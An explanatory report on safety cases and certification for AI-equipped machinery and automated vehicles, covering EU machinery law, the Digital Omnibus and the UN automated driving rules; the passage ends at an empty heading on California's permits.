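# Safety cases for AI in industry: what they can and cannot support in evaluation and certification

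## What is a safety case, and what does certification add to it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear operators, railways, oil companies and armed forces have written safety cases for decades, often because regulators require them. Some makers of machines and vehicles that contain artificial intelligence now write them too. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security or reliability, but for safety the two terms mean the same thing.

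Certification is a separate process from making a safety case. An outside body examines a product against published requirements and issues a certificate if it finds that the product meets them. Many products are certified without a safety case, and a company can write a safety case without having a certifier review it.

Nobody can show that a system is absolutely safe, which is why the definition contains the word "acceptably". Kelly (2003) explains in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that the author of a safety case has to convince someone that the system is safe enough, measured against some notion of tolerable risk. Safety also depends on how and where the system is used. Kelly gives the example of a house brick, which nobody could argue is safe without first settling what people will do with it. Work on the safety case continues from the start of development until the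 system is decommissioned, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

### The parts of the argument

A hypothetical but ordinary driverless forklift moves pallets around a warehouse where people also work on foot. A camera on the forklift feeds images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on example images. When the network's output indicates a person ahead, the controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The forklift encounters a person about once per hour of operation. The manufacturer trained the network before delivery and then froze it, so it does not keep learning in the warehouse.

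A case for it can follow the pattern that Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses for an insulin pump. There the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and below it stands one claim for each hazard in the pump's hazard log (low blood sugar, high blood sugar, infection). For the forklift the tree might run like this:

- The forklift is acceptably safe for moving pallets in this warehouse, among staff on foot.
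  - The maker has identified every credible hazard.
  - The risk of striking a person is as low as reasonably practicable.
    - The camera system detects people ahead of the truck in time, and misses them no more often than a stated limit.
    - After a detection, the truck stops before it reaches the person.
    - If the camera system fails, or the light leaves its stated range, the truck stops anyway.
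    - The model on the truck is the version that the maker tested.
  - The risks from falling loads and battery fires are as low as reasonably practicable.

Each line is a claim, a statement that someone must show to be true. The links between the lines are the reasoning steps. The step beneath the top claim is an argument over hazards: the truck is acceptably safe if every hazard has been found and dealt with. This works only if the list of hazards is complete, so completeness has its own claim here. An author could instead make completeness an assumption, a statement deliberately left without support. Assessors have reason to examine assumptions closely, since a claim that is hard to prove can easily end up as one.

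The context specifies which truck and software version the claim covers, which aisles, what light and floor, what top speed, and what counts as "acceptably safe". Engineers call the stated working conditions the operational design domain. Evidence is at the bottom of the tree. For the forklift, it would include staged trials with people in the aisles, braking measurements under full load, tests with a disconnected camera, and version records. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists more types of evidence, including comparisons with a human or system baseline, structured expert judgement, logs from real operation, and evidence that explains how a model produces its behaviour.

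Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the logical form of a single step, with a claim *c* resting on sub-claims or evidence *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

*p*₁ AND *p*₂ AND … AND *p*ₙ IMPLIES *c*

Because "and" joins the premises, one false premise leaves the claim unsupported. Perfect brakes do not make up for a camera system that misses people. A step can also fail when every premise is true. Forklifts usually steer with their rear wheels, so the back of the truck swings out in a turn. The four claims about detection and stopping concern only people ahead of the truck, so all four could be true while it hits somebody standing beside it. This is why safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that their premises strongly support the conclusion but do not prove it.

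Engineers often draw such trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York and uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for reasoning steps and circles for evidence. The main alternative, Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, uses different shapes and arrows and puts more weight on the written justification of each step. Drawing an argument in either notation does not make it true, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) says this about GSN.

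### How the burden moved to the operator

Safety law long relied mainly on prescribing specific measures. A 1965 British rule, cited in Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), barred anyone from using a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A goal-based rule sets a goal and leaves the means open. The Factories Act 1961, for example, required secure fencing around every dangerous part of machinery but did not specify which parts were dangerous or what kind of fence was adequate.

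Many people credited the prescriptive rules for power presses with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that they would have done as well without active inspectors. But Rushby points out that prescriptive rules come from past accidents and do little to anticipate new ones, which matters more as systems become less like their predecessors.

British nuclear engineers wrote safety cases for reactor designs after the Windscale fire of 1957, and legislation in 1965 made these safety cases compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the approach a general basis by stating that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it and that regulations should set goals. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. The European directive that followed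 led to British rules in 1984 that required chemical manufacturers to write a safety report on their major hazards.

None of this applied to offshore oil before 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. The energy secretary told Parliament in November 1990 that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which had led to successful prosecution of the operator (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen's inquiry identified poor communication and weak management as the underlying causes of the disaster. The first of its 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

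Parliament responded with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. They took effect on 31 May 1993, and from the end of November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, had accepted its safety case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division when he wrote *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), explains that the onshore reports of 1984 only had to give information, whereas the offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate and that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. An operator could leave out a precaution only if it could prove that the cost, time and trouble were so disproportionate to the risk that requiring the precaution would be unreasonable.

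Operators under this regime must still follow prescribed rules. Wilkinson observes that once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence by running the plant in any other way, so operators in effect write binding rules for themselves. This freedom also has a drawback, because a case written for one system may be read critically only by its developers and the regulator, whereas a standard has many critical readers. Rushby would therefore derive the outline of each case from templates that a whole professional community has reviewed critically.

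Computers led engineers to make the argument in a safety case explicit. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for emergency shutdown and other functions. Rushby recounts that the engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computer systems into it, so they required an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals.

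### What a safety case is not

A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For the forklift, it might rank collisions with people above dropped pallets. It informs the safety case but does not replace it. Barrell describes numerical risk assessment as a tool to assist decisions, to be combined with engineering judgement. A test report records what happened under certain conditions, such as 2,000 staged crossings in good light. The argument in the safety case has to address whether those crossings resemble a night shift in December.

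The technical file is the legal dossier a manufacturer assembles for a product. It contains drawings, calculations, the risk assessment, test reports, instructions and a list of the standards applied. Much of the evidence in a safety case may be in this file, but the file can be complete without explaining why its contents show that the machine is safe. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of industrial cases, found this gap even in documents labelled "safety case", which contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. He calls evidence without argument "unexplained". Hawkins quotes the official review of the Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, which dismissed the aircraft's safety case as essentially a paperwork exercise.

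### What certification adds

Before selling the forklift in the European Union, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. The maker may do this alone for many products, but some require a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised for the task, which issues a certificate if the product passes. The legal requirements are broad, so makers usually work from harmonised standards. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

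Stopping for people is a safety function because its failure directly raises the risk of harm. Standards grade how reliable such a function must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849, for machinery, uses performance levels from PL a to PL e. PL d, the second highest, corresponds to an average of between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. These rates describe random hardware failures, but a camera system can miss a person even when every part is working, so it is a stretch to read PL d as a limit on missed people. Read that way, it would allow fewer than one miss in a million encounters, since the forklift meets about one person an hour.

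An integrity level can itself be challenged. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a plant with a SIL 4 primary protection system and a SIL 2 backup. A reader of the argument could reasonably ask whether anyone had shown that those levels suit the hazards.

Certification adds an assessor who did not build the product, applies requirements that the maker did not choose, and can refuse certification. This matters because a safety case can be better or worse than the practice it describes. Wilkinson reports well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made conditions look better than they were. Certification adds little new evidence beyond any tests that the certifier runs or orders.

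Certification also does not necessarily supply an argument. HSE accepts or rejects the operator's own reasoning, but a body that certifies against a standard mostly checks for the evidence the standard requires. Rushby notes that the reasons why this evidence should be enough are left unstated. His example is DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs and give no explicit rationale for them. The committee that wrote them presumably had a rationale, so the certificate rests on the committee's unwritten argument. This is fine as long as the new product resembles the ones the committee had in mind.

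### Why a learned component is a new problem

Many driverless trucks detect people with a laser scanner and use a rule written by an engineer to cut the drive if the beam returns from inside a set zone. An assessor can read the rule, trace it to the requirement and test it at the edge of the zone. Most software standards call for the same kind of tracing and checking on a larger scale, from system requirements through more detailed requirements to the code, with checks at each step.

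The forklift's camera system has no such rule for an assessor to read, because nobody wrote down what a person looks like. Engineers collected images, marked the people in them, and ran an algorithm that adjusted a very large number of numerical settings until the network's outputs matched the marks. An assessor can confirm that the code performs its arithmetic correctly without knowing how the network will respond to a worker crouching behind a pallet in a reflective jacket. A network that passes a test on one image may still fail on a slightly different one.

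Retraining makes this worse. When a programmer changes one line, reviewers can often work out which other functions the change affects. Training on new images can change all the settings at once, so a version that is better at detecting crouching workers may be worse at detecting people on ladders. Freezing the model ensures that the safety case describes the version running on the truck, at least until the maker releases an update, but it doesn't show reviewers what rule the model follows.

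Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing in 2022 for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, concluded that standardised assessment procedures were increasingly reaching their limits with autonomous systems. They recommend assurance cases because the method suits technologies with too little safety experience to support a fixed assessment procedure. They want regulators to concentrate on the essential claims near the top of the argument, since a detailed requirement lower down may not belong in a valid argument for a particular product. The manufacturer would then build the lower part. Somebody still has to decide how many people the system may miss under the top-level claim.

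## What must makers of AI-equipped machinery in the European Union prove, and does a safety case count?

European machinery law sets broad safety goals and requires the manufacturer to show that the machine meets them. It gives no figure for how many people the forklift may fail to detect. In December 2026 the goals still come from the Machinery Directive of 2006, but from 20 January 2027 they come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. (The version printed in 2023 gives 14 January, which the legislators later corrected.) Trucks that makers have already supplied lawfully under the Directive may stay on the market.

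### What the manufacturer has to show

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, and a machine must meet all those that apply to its hazards. The maker starts with a risk assessment, which must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It must then reduce the risks in a fixed order, first through safer design, then through protective devices, and last through warnings to users. For the forklift, the maker should consider a lower top speed before relying on a camera, and a camera before relying on a warning sign.

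Several of the requirements match claims in the forklift's safety case. A fault in the control system must not create a hazardous situation, which is close to the claim that the truck stops if the camera system fails. The truck must be able to identify its safety software at any time and must collect evidence of changes to it. It must also log each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. These records would support the claim that the model on the truck is the version the maker tested.

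The forklift is also "autonomous mobile machinery", so the Regulation requires a supervisory function where relevant. This function lets a person remotely receive information from the truck and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The truck must not be able to run while the function is off. But the truck's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders, so the maker can't argue that the supervisor will protect people the camera misses.

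The hardest requirement for a learned component to meet is that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If a wrong output from the network counts as such an error, failing to detect one person in the truck's path would breach the requirement, and no camera system of this kind could meet it alone. Annex III accepts that some objectives may be unattainable with the state of the art. The maker must then come as close to them as possible, but the annex doesn't specify how close that is. The maker has to justify the remaining risk, which is what the top level of a safety case is meant to do.

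The Regulation requires a technical file but not a safety case. The file must state the protective measure taken for each applicable requirement. If safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker developed, tested and validated the system. National authorities can demand the safety software's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, but for a trained network that code would reveal little.

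*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mentions assurance arguments. ("Homologation" means official approval.) A maker may still write one. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a maker that uses a different technical solution can demonstrate in its file that it complies. A safety case is a reasonable way to do this, but unlike following a harmonised standard, it brings no presumption of conformity.

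### When a notified body must check

Makers of most machines assess their own products through internal production control, or module A. They compile the file, control production, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking.

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Every product in Part A needs a notified body. A product in Part B needs one unless the maker has followed harmonised standards for that category that cover all the relevant requirements. (Common specifications, which the European Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing, have the same effect.)

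Neither Part A nor Part B lists forklifts, but their camera systems may be covered. Part B includes certain circular saws and presses, and protective devices that detect people. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. The Regulation defines a safety component as something sold separately, so how the rules apply to a forklift depends partly on who supplies its camera system.

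| Camera system | Entry in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Not self-evolving, built into the truck by the truck's maker | None | The maker alone |
| Not self-evolving, sold separately | Part B, detectors of people | The maker alone if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving, built into the truck | Part A, embedded systems | A notified body, for that system only |
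| Self-evolving, sold separately | Part A, safety components | A notified body |

Under the rules in the upper half of the table, the forklift's maker can develop a camera system that isn't self-evolving and install it in its own trucks without anyone outside the company examining it before sale, but may need a notified body if it sells the same system to a competitor. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, suggest that machinery with such a system built in may also need a notified body. That is hard to reconcile with Annex I, since only Part A has an entry for embedded systems.

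A maker that needs a notified body has three routes, which Locherer and colleagues set out:

- **Type examination (modules B and C).** The notified body examines a specimen of the product and its documentation. The maker then has to ensure that every later unit matches the specimen.
- **Full quality assurance (module H).** The notified body assesses the maker's quality management system.
- **Unit verification (module G).** The notified body examines the individual product that the maker intends to sell.

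For a forklift made in series, type examination lets the assessor examine the camera system most directly. Full quality assurance focuses more on how the company works, and unit verification best suits a one-off machine. On any route, a notified body that finds a requirement unmet must demand corrections and withhold its certificate or approval.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The forklift's frozen network evolved during training but does not evolve in the warehouse.

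Wolny and colleagues, two of whom work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, read the phrase as covering only systems that continue to learn in use, which would exclude frozen models. Locherer and colleagues, from two German universities and the sensor maker ifm electronic, think the phrase could also mean any software obtained through machine learning. They think someone must resolve this ambiguity before makers can assign machines to the right category. The testing company Intertek (2025) says the term covers far more than many technologists might assume, but Intertek would get more work from a broad reading, so its view deserves somewhat less weight.

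The wording mostly favours the narrow reading. Annex III requires makers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which fits a system that changes after sale much better than one that doesn't. The preamble also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can't learn. But the same sentence describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which hardly fits a trained network.

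The legislators' reasons support the broad reading. According to the preamble, self-evolving systems belong in Annex I because their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity might make harm more likely and more severe. A frozen network can be just as opaque and as dependent on its training data. The narrow reading would also leave Part A with very little to cover. Annex III forbids changes to settings or rules during a machine's learning phase if they could lead to a hazard, so few makers are likely to let a safety function keep learning in use. Under the narrow reading, most learned safety functions would therefore not need outside assessment, even though their opacity was one of the reasons for requiring it.

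Wolny and colleagues probably have the better reading of the text, but if a national authority later prefers the broad reading, a maker that relied on theirs will have put the forklift on sale without a required certificate.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Both papers describe machinery makers as having to follow two sets of AI rules at once, which was correct when the papers were published. Wolny and colleagues explain that the AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product and the product law requires a third-party assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Locherer and colleagues add that a notified body would also have checked machinery against parts of the AI Act, with access to the training data and the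 model, and that the model might have needed retraining if the evidence fell short.

Wolny and colleagues noticed that this made a product's risk class depend on whether standards committees had finished the relevant standard. A people detector with a frozen model, sold separately, would need assessment by a notified body as long as no harmonised standard covered it, and would therefore be high-risk. Once a standard appeared and the maker followed it, the same detector would no longer be high-risk.

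The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, ended the double regime for machinery, mainly by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, while only a few of its provisions apply to products under Section B laws, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

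The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council of member states. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

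The legislators' stated reason was that the two laws might overlap. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the change as removing overlapping requirements while keeping an equivalent level of health and safety. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association with an interest in the outcome, had welcomed the deal in May, claiming in *AI omnibus* (2026) that it would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. The Omnibus is inconsistent about the overlap, since another paragraph of its preamble describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them".

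Trade unions opposed the move. Gazete Makina, a Turkish publication, reports that unions and worker representatives had warned that weakening the sectoral rules and the definition of a "safety component" could have serious consequences for occupational safety. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects more specifically that the change temporarily leaves machinery makers without an equivalent set of AI rules for safety functions. The German standards commission KAN also notes, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

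The complaint about a gap is correct, but the move to Section B isn't the main cause. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products, which would have applied by August 2027, to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had no such rules in force before then even without the move. The greater danger for workers is that the Commission finishes the delegated acts late or writes weaker requirements into them. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, likewise concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

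The objection to the new definition of a safety component is weaker for the forklift. An AI system now fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. This gives providers some room to describe their products favourably. But a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended. A camera system that has to stop the forklift when someone is in its path qualifies on both grounds.

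The disputed phrase in Annex I affects who checks the forklift. More seriously, it may also decide whether AI-specific rules apply to the truck at all. The delegated act will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, and Wolny and colleagues hold that a system is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. They also hold that frozen models are not self-evolving. If both points are right, a frozen camera system built into the truck by its own maker needs no notified body and is not high-risk, so the new AI requirements would not apply to it.

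Until the new requirements arrive, the existing ones in Annex III apply in full. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus lets makers use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until there are equivalent standards for machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers without harmonised standards to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

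### Requirements without an argument

A maker could follow all these rules and still not know whether its truck was safe. Wolny and colleagues identify two gaps in the framework. First, neither the laws nor their preambles explain why a machine that meets every requirement is safe. In a safety case, the requirements would be sub-claims supporting the claim that the machine is safe, but here the argument linking them is missing. Without that argument, nobody can check whether the list of requirements is complete.

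The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring the maker's own risk assessment to cover all relevant risks, including any that the legislators did not foresee. But this leaves the maker responsible for finding them all. The forklift's maker would have to notice the danger from the truck's swinging rear, and then either explain why a forward-facing camera is enough or add another detector.

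The second gap concerns the harmonised standards, which the Commission orders through formal requests to the European standards organisations. Wolny and colleagues found that the requests do not state how detailed the standards need to be. A standard for the forklift might require only that the camera system detect people reliably, or it might require the system to detect a crouching adult at four metres in dim light, with a stated limit on misses. The maker would know what to measure only with the more detailed standard. Each harmonised standard now includes an annex that links its sections to the legal requirements, but Wolny and colleagues think these annexes don't make the links clear enough.

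More detail would not solve everything, because a learned component can do well on a detailed test for the wrong reason. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a test in which a sensor must detect a black cylinder. This can be a sensible check of a conventional sensor, but a network could easily learn to recognise the items in a published test catalogue. Its result would then be weak evidence of how well it detects a person in a dark jacket.

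The main machinery standards do not supply the missing step either. Wolny and colleagues report that none of IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO 12100 deals with safety cases, although the steps ISO 12100 sets out for finding hazards and reducing risks could be used in one. They add that machine builders rarely write safety cases.

They make the same observation about two documents specifically on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, both led by the group that maintains IEC 61508. Locherer and colleagues disagree about TR 5469, which they list among the first standards to "mandate" an assurance argument. But TR 5469 is a technical report (TR), a type of ISO and IEC document that gives information and cannot impose requirements. It therefore can't mandate an assurance argument, though a maker may find its advice useful when building one.

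TS 22440 could go further, because a technical specification may contain requirements, but following it would not give a maker a presumption of conformity. That requires a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation.

### Has anyone certified a learned safety function?

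Neither Wolny and colleagues nor Locherer and colleagues name a learned safety function that a notified body has certified for machinery. Wolny and colleagues list saws that monitor the area around the blade, automated guided vehicles and autonomous construction vehicles as possible uses of safety-critical AI. They report that makers had introduced some of these as assistance functions, which could "eventually qualify as safety functions". Locherer and colleagues observe that notified bodies have an accepted, systematic approach for assessing conventional software but not AI. This suggests that any certified example was not well known by early 2026.

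Wolny and colleagues cite an AI hand guard for circular saws from the German manufacturer Altendorf. They class it as an assistance function, which affects what the maker has to prove. If a saw is acceptably safe with its ordinary guards and the maker claims no risk reduction from the AI system, the safety case doesn't need a claim about how often the system misses a hand. If the maker removed a guard because the system was there, the safety case would need that claim and evidence for it. Part B of Annex I lists certain manually fed saws, so the saw may need a notified body however its hand detector is classed.

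The line is less clear in law. Altendorf promotes the product as protection for hands, and the Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A maker can argue that if the detector fails, the saw is still as safe as an ordinary saw. This argument is weaker if users come to trust the detector and put their hands closer to the blade. The forklift's maker could use the same approach by keeping a certified laser scanner as the safety function and adding the camera as an extra. That wouldn't work for a truck that depends on the camera to stop for people.

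A maker that wants certification may have trouble finding an assessor. Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of notified bodies for AI-based safety systems. The Omnibus created a list of codes to show which AI systems each notified body under the AI Act is competent to assess. The list has a code for systems that process images and video but none for machinery, because machinery is no longer in Section A. Machinery assessors get their authorisation under the Machinery Regulation, which requires suitable technical knowledge and experience but does not mention expertise in AI.

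### What would make a safety case count

Without a precedent or a detailed standard, the maker has to persuade the notified body on the merits of its product. According to Wolny and colleagues, a safety case can demonstrate safety in a traceable way where there are no detailed requirements, and can connect broad requirements to specific evidence where standards exist but are general. Locherer and colleagues also want assessors to use such arguments, provided makers write them in a form that is easy to check.

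ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, had already made safety cases for AI in machinery one of its main recommendations. Rasmus Adler worked on both ExamAI and the paper with Wolny, so the two recommendations are not independent. Three years after ExamAI published its recommendations, Wolny and colleagues still could not find a detailed safety case for AI in machinery. They found published examples too abstract for practitioners to apply easily, and doubted that following the available guidance would guarantee an argument that notified bodies accept.

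They therefore propose that companies, researchers and institutions work together in public to build one worked example for a real autonomous machine. Participants would name the types of argument in it, challenge them, record the replies, and compare different ways of setting out the same reasoning. Researchers with a new method, such as a test of how well a network performs on altered images, could show exactly which claim it strengthens. The authors also want to use field data to check the example's assumptions and strengthen the argument over time.

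Such an example could save the forklift's maker from inventing its argument alone and give the assessor something to compare that argument with. It would also let many critics look for weak steps, as would the community-reviewed templates that Rushby wants. But when the paper appeared in 2025, its authors were still looking for a suitable machine and asking readers for suggestions. Even a finished example would have no legal force, and a notified body could reject a case that followed it closely.

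## Which industries already approve AI systems on the strength of a safety case?

Several industries require a safety case for the approval or use of an AI system, but none approves a system on a safety case alone. Railways and England's health service apply the same safety case rules to machine-learned components as to conventional software. Requirements for road vehicles are newer. California adopted its requirement in April 2026, and the United Nations rules of June 2026 should take effect at the end of January 2027. Aviation regulators instead give the applicant a list of objectives to meet.

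### The United Nations rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems at a Geneva meeting of the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common technical rules for vehicles. An automated driving system performs the whole task of driving, often only in certain places and conditions, so the rules exclude systems that merely assist a human driver. They apply to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, so they don't cover warehouse forklifts, for example.

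*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". The manufacturer writes the safety case and must argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. It must describe that domain in detail, including road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic, and show how it found and dealt with the hazards. The argument resembles the forklift's tree of claims, with "no unreasonable risk" at the top instead of "as low as reasonably practicable".

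The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling risk from development through to use on the road. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. An approval authority can't re-examine every design decision, so it needs some reason to trust the organisation that made them.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, interprets the rules to mean that no single method is sufficient. A simulator can run a huge number of situations but may model them inaccurately, a track tests a real vehicle but in few situations, and ordinary traffic seldom produces the rare events that matter most. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible and explain its limits. Sidley adds that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests before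 they accept a claim.

Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety-relevant data.

The UN rules contain few numerical pass marks. When Japan's representative presented the drafts in March 2026, he explained that they relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this is as demanding as the machinery rule that no error in the control logic may lead to a hazard. Unlike the machinery rule, the UN rules also specify how the manufacturer can justify the remaining risk, by arguing that it is not unreasonable.

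The main standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A draft of the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, may combine several approaches, and need not prefer any particular one. One manufacturer might compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, while another might model how an attentive driver would react in each situation. The choice of approach can decide whether the system passes, because a car could crash less often than the average human driver and still hit a child whom any attentive driver would have avoided.

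### One text under two treaties

Governments adopted the same rules for self-driving cars under two treaties with different legal effects. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, but a similar 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

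Under the 1958 agreement the text becomes UN Regulation No. 185, a basis for type approval. A national authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and the other countries applying the regulation then accept the result without further checks. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities also bound countries that only receive approved vehicles. The British representative replied that they bound only the authority granting the approval. If that authority accepts a weak safety case, the vehicles could therefore be sold in dozens of countries.

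Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation should take effect on 30 January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the start date about a month after the June vote, which doesn't fit the treaty procedure.) European authorities have some earlier experience, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

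Approval also leaves some legal questions about using the vehicle open. Gardner notes that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds its own authorisation, licensing and in-use supervision.

Under the 1998 agreement, the text is a Global Technical Regulation, which does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text after a vote, and any country that finds it cannot must explain why in writing. China told the other governments in January that its national rule would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" adopt the text.

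### What the approval authorities still have to settle

Manufacturers may be able to apply for approval before they know how authorities will interpret the rules. The official guidance covers safety cases, simulation and the tests authorities can run to confirm a manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that governments could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, some weeks after Regulation 185 should take effect.

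The regulation also has internal gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper of September 2026 that found requirements with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The paper's options are to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. A safety case could partly make up for such gaps, since the manufacturer can argue that it meets a requirement even if the regulation doesn't specify a check. But two authorities might then accept very different arguments for the same requirement.

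Some developers now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan told the working group in October that such end-to-end systems give little insight into how they reach decisions, and that their behaviour is hard to reproduce or to trace to a cause after an accident. A safety case for a conventional design can have separate claims for detecting a pedestrian, predicting where she will walk and braking for her. For an end-to-end model, it is not obvious how to divide the argument. Japan proposed a process for identifying the issues and then amending the rules, but no specific requirements.

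The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI by auditing the manufacturer's management system for data, model development, testing and changes. According to its presentation, one advantage is that authorities would need no special tests for AI and would not have to re-approve model updates. But good procedures are only indirect evidence about a particular model, because a company can follow them carefully and still train a network that fails to detect people in wheelchairs.

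Britain and its approval authority, the VCA, have also examined whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the vehicle, so that a system used in several vehicle types would not be assessed repeatedly. The difficulties they list include dividing the requirements between the companies, suppliers withholding information, and uncertainty over who is legally responsible. The forklift's maker would face the same difficulties if it bought its camera system from a supplier, because the claim about detection would depend on evidence held by another company.

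The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but cautions against treating them as the "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). This caution is fair, because no authority has yet used the rules to approve a vehicle.

### California's permits

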